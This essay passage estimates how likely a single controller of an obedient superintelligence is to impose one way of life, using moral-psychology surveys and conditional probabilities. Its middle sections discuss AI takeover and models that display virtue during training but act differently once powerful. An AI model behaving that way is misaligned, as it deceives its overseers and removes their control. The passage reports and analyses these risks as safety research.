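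Herd thinks powerful people are somewhat worse than average, but believes that competition for power corrupts them, rather than power itself. Every ruler in history could lose power, and many feared torture or death for themselves and their families if they did. Herd attributes most of the remaining harm to greed and ignorance. For example, King Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congo for its rubber, and a Soviet party chief who had promised Khrushchev he would triple his region's meat production slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

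An obedient superintelligence would give its ruler safety, unlimited wealth and accurate advice. The ruler would then give up almost nothing by being generous, so even slight goodwill towards strangers should be enough to make their lives good. Herd also expects the ruler to change over decades or centuries, by hearing criticism without having to fear it and asking the AI whether the critics had a point.

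Herd expects this reflection to lead most people to "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", by which he means valuing the freedom and wellbeing of all sentient beings while keeping plenty of resources for one's own projects. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%. Even so, he presents one-person control only as possibly the least bad option, and would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better.

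Herd's opponent draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. In the opponent's view, abuse depends mostly on how much more powerful the ruler is than the victims. Rulers also like to hear agreement, so they would choose an AI that flattered them and let them lose touch with reality. A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good could still impose a religion or an ideology, for example through conversion therapy for gay people.

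Leopold's case cannot settle this because he had both more power and more to gain in the Congo. He ruled there without the parliament and free press he faced in Belgium, and he could profit from rubber. One critic called Herd's post wishful thinking, arguing that someone who hurts others for a small profit is already a bad person. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to such a ruler, and that for the future to be good on average, people need only have more empathy than sadism.

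The bigger problem with applying Herd's 90 to 99% figure to imposed uniformity is that his range of fairly good outcomes includes a future locked into traditional values in which everyone is happy. He regards the erasure of cultures as bad, but better than extinction. So his figure could be correct even if most controllers imposed a single way of life.

The comparison of empathy with sadism also leaves out the most relevant kind of person, who coerces others for the good of their souls.

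### When changing a belief feels like betrayal

Reflection can change people's values only as far as they are willing to revise them. Someone who values kindness can usually accept a better account of what is kind. But to someone who values obedience to scripture or tradition for its own sake, even being willing to revise the rules may seem disloyal, and a persuasive argument from an AI may look like a temptation.

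Such a person could think hard for a century and become stricter. A ruler who let unbelievers worship in peace might notice that the holy text forbids this and ban their worship to be consistent. Herd expects secure reflection to make a person's values more coherent, and accepts that this is bad if the values are bad to begin with.

Others expect some people to resist. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people with superintelligent advice might deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity or ideology. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* names malevolence and ideological fanaticism. It points out that fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer.

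*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed with a statement that humanity ought to make a hell for the wicked if there is not one already. Agreeing with this statement does not mean that someone would build a hell, but a controller would be able to. Pakistan is far more religious than the United Kingdom, so the similar figures suggest that a wish for extreme punishment does not closely follow how religious a country is.

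Herd relies heavily on time, and doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries. Even a small chance each year that a ruler becomes more open-minded adds up. But the ruler could also prevent any later change, for example by telling the AI never to raise doubts again. Suppose the yearly chance of opening up is *a*, the yearly chance of closing off is *b*, and whichever happens first is permanent. The chance that the ruler eventually opens up is then *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1% and *b* is 3%, that chance is 25%, however long the ruler lives. For someone who sees revision as betrayal, *a* is probably low and *b* high.

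The end point Herd expects is also open to doubt. Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI, thinks that finding a universally accepted way to reflect on values would take a philosophical breakthrough. Dai also suspects that morality is partly a competition for status. Libertarian utilitarianism is popular among the people who discuss these questions online, so it might seem a more natural end point to them than to a bishop or an ayatollah. One reader of the debate similarly argued that an AI adviser could just as truthfully tell a ruler that studying Confucianism or Christianity would bring more fulfilment.

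### What might loosen the rules anyway

A devout controller could still change a rule without giving up the value behind it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that people would come to agree about morality, but notes that much apparent moral disagreement is really about facts. The families in Bhubaneswar, for example, would lose one reason for their rule against widows eating fish if an AI convinced them that fish does not stimulate sexual appetite.

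Technology that lets a controller enforce rules about private behavior could also make some of those rules unnecessary. This seems especially likely for preventive rules. A controller who could see all gambling directly, for example, would not need to ban chess to prevent it, as the Taliban once did.

Facts would not persuade a controller to relax every rule, because people's discomfort with an act can predict whether they condemn it better than their beliefs about harm do, as it did in Brazil and Philadelphia. An AI also could not run an experiment to find out what happens after death.

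Safety might also make a controller less demanding, though probably more about loyalty than about dress or marriage. But an army of AIs wouldn't reassure an authoritarian in Stenner's sense, who is threatened by variety itself. David Althaus, who studies fanaticism, suggests that once everyone has plenty, people may disagree less about jobs and prices and more about ultimate values, and may compete more for status.

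Traditions can also change from within. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. The bishops presented this as a development of Catholic teaching, so a loyal Catholic could accept it without feeling disloyal. An AI could help a controller find a way to make this kind of change much faster. But the Church had bishops from many countries who could argue with one another, and they could see Catholics flourishing in the United States, where the state enforced no faith. A controller who had already made everyone alike would have no such example to learn from.

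Even if Herd is right about the long run, the people alive at the start might spend their whole lives under the old rules. He concedes that the transition could be rough.

### If nobody controlled the AI

The danger of a bad controller can seem like a reason to let an AI rule by itself. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it on its own, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

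Davidson starts by arguing that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, while developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. But an AI that takes over is not a typical AI. AIs' values could vary more widely than people's, which becomes a serious problem if an AI takes over because its values are bad.

AIs could have better values than humans on average, yet the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do. As a made-up example, suppose the goodness of values follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those below −1 seize power, the humans among them average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

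Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the danger from AI, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on how willing it is to cooperate than on how good its goals are. Developers could fail to teach an AI to accept human control but still give it fairly good values, while a person who takes over the world may well be ruthless, vengeful or sadistic. But Davidson grants that a secure ruler has less reason to mistreat people, and notes that future AIs may spend most of their training on completing tasks rather than learning to be kind.

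The replies under the forum version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, focus on that concession. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with Davidson only if alignment turns out to be easy. He expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and thought this would make alignment much harder. Another reader noted that systems trained this way often end up with goals their trainers never intended, and argued that an AI with such goals is far more likely than a human to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A third person doubted this last claim, because past conquerors needed other people and a ruler with AIs would not.

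A person controlling an obedient AI seems more likely to impose one way of life than an AI with strange goals, and the difference is clearer here than for harm in general. One participant observed that most people have beliefs about how others ought to live, and that these beliefs "can be quite ugly". An AI with strange goals would have no obvious reason to care whether or how people pray. It might kill or displace people regardless of their beliefs, which would be worse than enforcing a dress code but is a different danger from imposed uniformity.

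An AI whose training mostly succeeded might also impose one way of life. Davidson remarks in passing that today's systems are good by "liberal Western" standards. An AI that held those standards and took over might press traditional communities to change, much as a controller devoted to equality would. Liberal values are not always a safeguard. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points to the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged while presenting themselves as defenders of freedom.

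### Language models' own moral foundations

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested how AI models respond to moral questions, including ones about these values. It asked 21 models to judge 116 short scenes that American adults had already rated from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In another, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders.

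On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Each company's larger and more capable models also tended to be further from the human answers. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may conflict with honesty, which developers train for, but could not test this. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the human answers come from a single sample of Americans.

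Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) later studied 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and found a distinct pattern of internal activity for each moral foundation. The patterns formed while the models were learning to predict text, and further training altered some of them. Artificially strengthening a pattern shifted the model's moral judgements predictably.

A model's answers also depend on whom it is asked to imitate. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models playing people from different cultures. Their scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with the culture, and much more than those for care and fairness.

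A controller who wanted a devout assistant could ask an obedient AI to be one, or alter the model directly. People could therefore learn little about life under that controller from the AI's default answers. Low scores for purity would offer some protection only if the AI could refuse instructions, which a fully obedient AI could not do.

The scores seem more relevant to an AI that nobody controls, but they are still weak evidence. Developers reward models for acceptable answers, and a capable system with unacceptable goals would also have reason to give them. A commenter on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* describes how a model that has learned to display virtue without caring about it might behave differently once it had great power. Evidence from inside the models avoids part of this problem, but a pattern for purity shows only that a model can recognize the concept, which an AI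 would need to do to understand devout people, whatever its goals.

A misaligned superintelligence's training would also have failed in some important way, so the answers earlier models learned to give are a poor guide to its goals. And those models rated only how wrong an act was, not whether anyone should stop it.

### One controller or several

Control by several people might reduce the risk without giving power to an AI. The size of the reduction depends on how they share power. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of possible controllers would impose one way of life, and that three controllers come to power independently.

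| Arrangement | Chance that everyone lives under an imposer's rules | Chance that at least some people do |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 20% | 20% |
| Three controllers, all of whom must agree | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Three controllers who decide by majority | 10% | 10% |
| Three controllers who each rule a third of the world | 0.8% | 49% |

Giving each controller a veto works best. Dividing the world makes it more likely that somebody suffers, and still leaves an average of 20% of people under an imposer. But people usually have somewhere else to go, if the controllers let them leave. The table assumes three imposers want the same rules. If they wanted different rules, a veto would stop them all.

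The weakest assumption is that each person's values are independent of the others'. Three generals from one army, or three founders of one company, probably share much of their outlook. If their values were identical, either all three would impose one way of life or none would, and every figure in the table would go back to 20%.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million people should hold power if the aim is the best possible future, provided they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. According to the essay, these numbers depend heavily on guesswork.

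One part of the model divides powerholders into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing lives of many kinds. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty. "Easygoers" are satisfied with a good life nearby and leave distant galaxies to the others. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of those galaxies, *B* / (*B* + *R*).

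If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, a single powerholder achieves an average of 0.01% of the possible value. With 10,000 powerholders the average is about 43%, and it levels off at 50% as more are added. If 1 person per million would also destroy everything if they could, the average is still about 43% with 10,000 powerholders but drops to 18% with 1 million.

Whether others could make a deal with a controller who holds binding values depends partly on how widely the controller wants their rules to apply. A controller who cares only about the purity of their own people might be an easygoer and could coexist with almost anyone, while one who wants every settlement in every galaxy to keep the same law would be a rival.

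Powerholders could also agree to pool resources for something they all value a little, such as a right to leave any community. Suppose each values a unit spent on that right at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on their own creed. If *N* powerholders each give one unit, each loses 1 and gains *N* × *m*, so the deal is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If they care about the right a hundredth as much as their creeds, at least 100 of them must join. This assumes they are willing to trade at all, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that people often refuse to compromise on values they hold sacred.

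A smaller number of powerholders may be enough to improve reflection. Forethought expects that going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100 would bring most of the benefit of having equals who disagree. A lone ruler may hear only from people who depend on the ruler's favour, and a small group with one ideology may be little better. A group that included both an AI company's leaders and politicians from a rival background would hear more real disagreement.

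Herd also thinks a small group would be safer than one person, provided its members cooperate. His opponent fears that several rulers would compete, and that those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Competing rulers would also have enemies, unlike a single secure ruler, and therefore a reason to demand loyalty.

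## Combining the evidence into an estimate

For a single controller, the five claims reduce to four probabilities. One is the chance that the controller puts binding values first, which combines the claims about how common such people are and whether the routes to power favour them. The other three claims each have their own probability.

| Question about the controller | Lowest value | Highest value |
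|---|---|---|
| Do they put binding values first? | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| If so, do they want those values enforced by coercion? | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| If so, do they want this for everyone? | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| If so, do they still want it after years of secure power? | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| All four together | 0.12% | 21.6% |

The ranges are assumptions for illustration, and a reasonable person could defend others. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 0.1%, multiplying the highest gives about 22%, and multiplying the midpoints gives 3.6%. All these figures apply only if somebody has become a controller.

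The estimate comes near the top or bottom of its range only if all four inputs are extreme. If every value within an input's range is equally likely and the four inputs vary independently, about nine in ten results fall between roughly 1% and 9%. But someone gloomy about human nature will probably choose high values for all four, so two people who disagree about the risk could easily reach estimates near opposite ends of the range.

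*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses the same method for a different danger, a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power, and puts the overall risk above 10% by 2070. Carlsmith gave numbers because they communicate a best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. Here, too, two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 50 can at least find out which step they disagree about.

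### Why each number depends on the ones before it

Multiplying two percentages correctly gives the share of Muslims who want sharia for everyone, because the second percentage covers only people counted in the first. In Egypt, Pew Research Center found that 74% of Muslims want sharia as official law and nearly three-quarters of that group want it for everyone, which comes to 55% of all Muslims there.

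The estimate will be wrong if every step uses the rate for the whole population. When people in Brazil and Philadelphia were asked about stories of harmless acts, they wanted the person stopped or punished in 55% of answers and condemned the custom abroad in 57%. Multiplying these gives 31%, but people did both in 43% of answers, because those who wanted the person stopped or punished were more likely to condemn the custom abroad (78%, against 57% overall).

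Multiplying the traits' overall rates understates the share of people who have all of them, by a larger factor with each added trait. Suppose one person in ten is a hardliner with an independent 90% chance of each of the four traits in the table, and everyone else has an independent 10% chance of each. Each trait then has an overall rate of 18%, and multiplying the four rates gives 0.1%. The true share of people with all four traits is 6.6%, more than 60 times as high. The chance of having each trait, given the earlier ones, rises from 18% for the first to 50%, 82% and 89% for the others, because hardliners make up more and more of the people who have all the traits so far.

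Real populations show similar but weaker links. Pew Research Center found that Muslims in Russia who pray several times a day are 37 percentage points more likely to want sharia as official law than those who pray less often. The average for all Russian Muslims would therefore be a poor guide to what a devout controller would want.

*Multiple stage fallacy* describes a case where this kind of estimate went wrong. In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures still implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination. Passing the early stages was itself evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.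 Similarly, a controller who wants to coerce everyone is already unusual, so what ordinary people would do with secure power is weak evidence of what that controller would do.

People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so adding steps lowers the estimate. Two more steps at 0.7 each, such as whether the controller would jail people and whether they would monitor homes, would roughly halve it without any new evidence. Carlsmith gives the same warning.

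The product also leaves out controllers who have no wish to coerce anyone at first but might develop one later, for example after deciding that their scripture requires it. It is therefore a lower bound on the chance that a controller has binding values and imposes one way of life.

Multiplying truly conditional probabilities is valid, so the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes from problems like these that nobody should reason this way. But the product is only as good as the numbers people choose, and it is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding who is right.

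### The evidence behind the four numbers

The first number is based on the most data, though none of the data come from likely controllers. In *Seeing beyond political affiliations*, 108 American Republicans averaged 26.56 for care and fairness and 25.34 for loyalty, authority and purity. The averages for 206 Democrats were 29.19 and 20.52. How much the gap between the two scores varied from person to person can be calculated from the published test results. If the gap follows a bell curve, about 40% of the Republicans and 10% of the Democrats scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness.

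Those shares are consistent with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, but many of these people had nearly equal scores for the two sets of values. Only about 10% of the Republicans would have favoured binding values by five points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of either score.

*Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* (Skalski‐Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) sorted 927 Canadians into groups with similar patterns of scores. One group scored high on all five foundations, one scored high mainly on care and fairness, and one scored low on all five. No group put binding values first. The paper cites a nationally representative study in New Zealand that found the same three patterns and a moderate one. People who put binding values well ahead of care may therefore be too rare, or too varied, to form a group of their own. This supports the lower half of the range, unless such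 people are more likely than others to gain power.

The evidence on coercion is less direct. Among the Italian students, binding values correlated at .27 to .54 with wanting a stricter country, but that question was about social norms, not police or prisons. The American sentencing study did ask about prison, mostly for acts that were already crimes. *Exploring Different Types of the Authoritarian Syndrome* (Dilling, Cena and colleagues) found eight authoritarian profiles in the German population. Some combined strong aggression with right-wing extremism, while others showed little or no hostility to other groups. So even among people with authoritarian leanings, the wish to attack those who differ is far from universal.

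The polls on sharia come closest to measuring the third number. Among people who wanted religious law, the share who would apply it to all citizens ran from 19% to 74%. The range could therefore start at 0.2 instead of 0.3, which would lower the smallest product to 0.08%. But the polls cover one religion, are more than a decade old, and concern each respondent's own country, not the world.

There is no direct data on the fourth number. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd forecasts good outcomes in 90 to 99% of cases, a judgement based on psychology and history, but calls these guesses unreliable. Herd's post grew out of a debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, which includes the objection that a ruler could ask an AI to speed up their moral growth, but most people would never think to ask.

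### Which number matters most

Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, so the number with the widest range relative to its size matters most. The table varies one number at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| Number that varies | Result at its lowest value | Result at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Puts binding values first | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Wants coercion | 1.8% | 5.4% |
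| Wants it for everyone | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Still wants it after years of secure power | 1.3% | 5.9% |

The estimate is most sensitive to whether the controller puts binding values first, which changes the result by a factor of 5. Whether the wish to impose one way of life persists once power is secure changes it by a factor of 4.5. This order depends on the assumed ranges. If the second probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95, which is hard to rule out, it would change the result by a factor of 9.5 and rank first.

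Researchers could narrow the range for the first number by questioning people who could plausibly become controllers. They can do little to narrow the last one, so even if they knew the other three exactly, the result would still be uncertain by a factor of 4.5.

An assessor can use the same arithmetic to see how facts about a particular candidate would change the estimate. At the midpoints, the chance that a controller has binding values and imposes them on everyone is 3.6%. It rises to 12% for someone who is known to put binding values first, to 30% if that person also wants coercion, and to 55% if they want it for everyone. Learning about coercion and scope together raises the figure more than learning about values does.

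With the first three numbers at their midpoints, about 6.6% of possible controllers would already want to force binding values on everyone before they had secure power. That is close to the estimate that 6 to 12% of humanity are fanatics. The agreement means little, though, because that estimate also counts communists and relies on different questions.

### A controller with other priorities

Binding values are a warning sign only if controllers who put them first are more likely to impose one way of life than controllers who put something else first, such as care, equality or their own wealth. If the chance for the first group is 12%, we still need the chance for the second group to compare it with. The table works through two invented cases, assuming that 30% of possible controllers put binding values first.

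| | Chances close together | Chances far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a controller with binding values first imposes uniformity | 12% | 12% |
| Chance that a controller with other priorities does | 10% | 1% |
| Overall chance of imposed uniformity | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| Overall chance if nobody with binding values first could become controller | 10% | 1% |
| Share of imposers who put binding values first | 34% | 84% |

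When people who hold binding values are only slightly more likely than others to impose uniformity, those values are almost useless as a warning sign. Keeping everyone who holds them away from power would lower the risk only from 10.6% to 10%, and would miss about two-thirds of the people who would impose uniformity. An assessor would do better to ignore moral foundations and ask about coercion directly.

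When the chances differ widely, the same exclusion would remove about three-quarters of the risk. It would still be a crude rule, because 88% of the people it excluded would never have imposed one way of life.

The evidence does not show which case is closer to the truth. Societies that put individuals first have more permissive everyday norms, which points towards a wide gap. The historical evidence is harder to interpret. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. These include the communist regimes of Stalin and Mao, Nazi Germany, and the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China. It also cites research in which extremists on both left and right supported democracy less than other people did. It is unclear which foundations Mao put first, so his rule could count against binding values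 or against other priorities.

The assumed ranges are also too wide to show whether controllers with binding values are more or less likely than others to impose uniformity. Under these ranges, the chance that a controller with binding values does so is anywhere from 1.2% to 43%. If the chance for other controllers were 5%, those with binding values could be anywhere from about a quarter as likely to almost nine times as likely to impose it.

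### Four ways to misread the data

The commonest mistakes in using this research put a wrong number into one of the four steps, usually one that is too high.

Quoting people's purity or loyalty scores without the same people's care scores is a sign of mistaking endorsement for priority. A subtler version of this mistake is comparing one group's priorities with another's. *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of 425 Portuguese adults in which Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira subtracted each person's average score from their score on each foundation. Conservatives prioritized binding values on this measure, and Dolan concludes that they often put the group before the individual.

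Under this method, conservatives can give binding values more relative weight than liberals do and still not put those values first. Suppose a liberal scores 5 for care and 2 for purity, and a conservative scores 4.5 and 4. After subtracting each person's average, purity is −1.5 for the liberal and −0.25 for the conservative, who still ranks care higher. When Costa and Moreira grouped people by their overall pattern, the group with the highest binding scores, about 26% of the sample, also scored high on care and fairness. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* describes an American experiment in which both liberals and conservatives treated care and fairness as far more important than binding values when a mental task distracted them from their moral judgements.

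It is a mistake to use a country's average to predict what a controller from Ethiopia or Sweden would do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of .83 between putting binding concerns first and strength of religious belief, but it compares whole societies, and links between individuals can be much weaker. The mistake can also make a risk look too small, since a strict controller could come from Sweden.

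**Reading disapproval as coercion.** This inference uses evidence about what people consider wrong to draw a conclusion about what they would forbid. Pew Research Center found that, in the typical country of every region, roughly 80% or more of Muslims call homosexuality, prostitution and suicide morally wrong. Yet only 12% in the typical Central Asian country and 18% in the typical Southern or Eastern European country want sharia as official law. Some of the others may want secular laws against the same acts, so the gap may overstate their tolerance. Treating everyone who disapproves as willing to coerce sets the second number in the estimate to 1 and raises the midpoint from 3.6% to 9.1%.

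**Reading rules for one's own group as rules for everyone.** People often make this mistake by citing a large percentage without saying whom the rule would cover. Pew Research Center's *New Pew Research Study Examines Social and Political Attitudes of Muslims Worldwide* puts support for official sharia in Morocco at 83%. Only 29% of those supporters would apply it to non-Muslims, so about 24% of Moroccan Muslims want it for everyone. Ignoring this distinction sets the third number to 1 and raises the midpoint estimate to 6.6%. Someone who also confused disapproval with coercion would get 16.5%, or 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 28.
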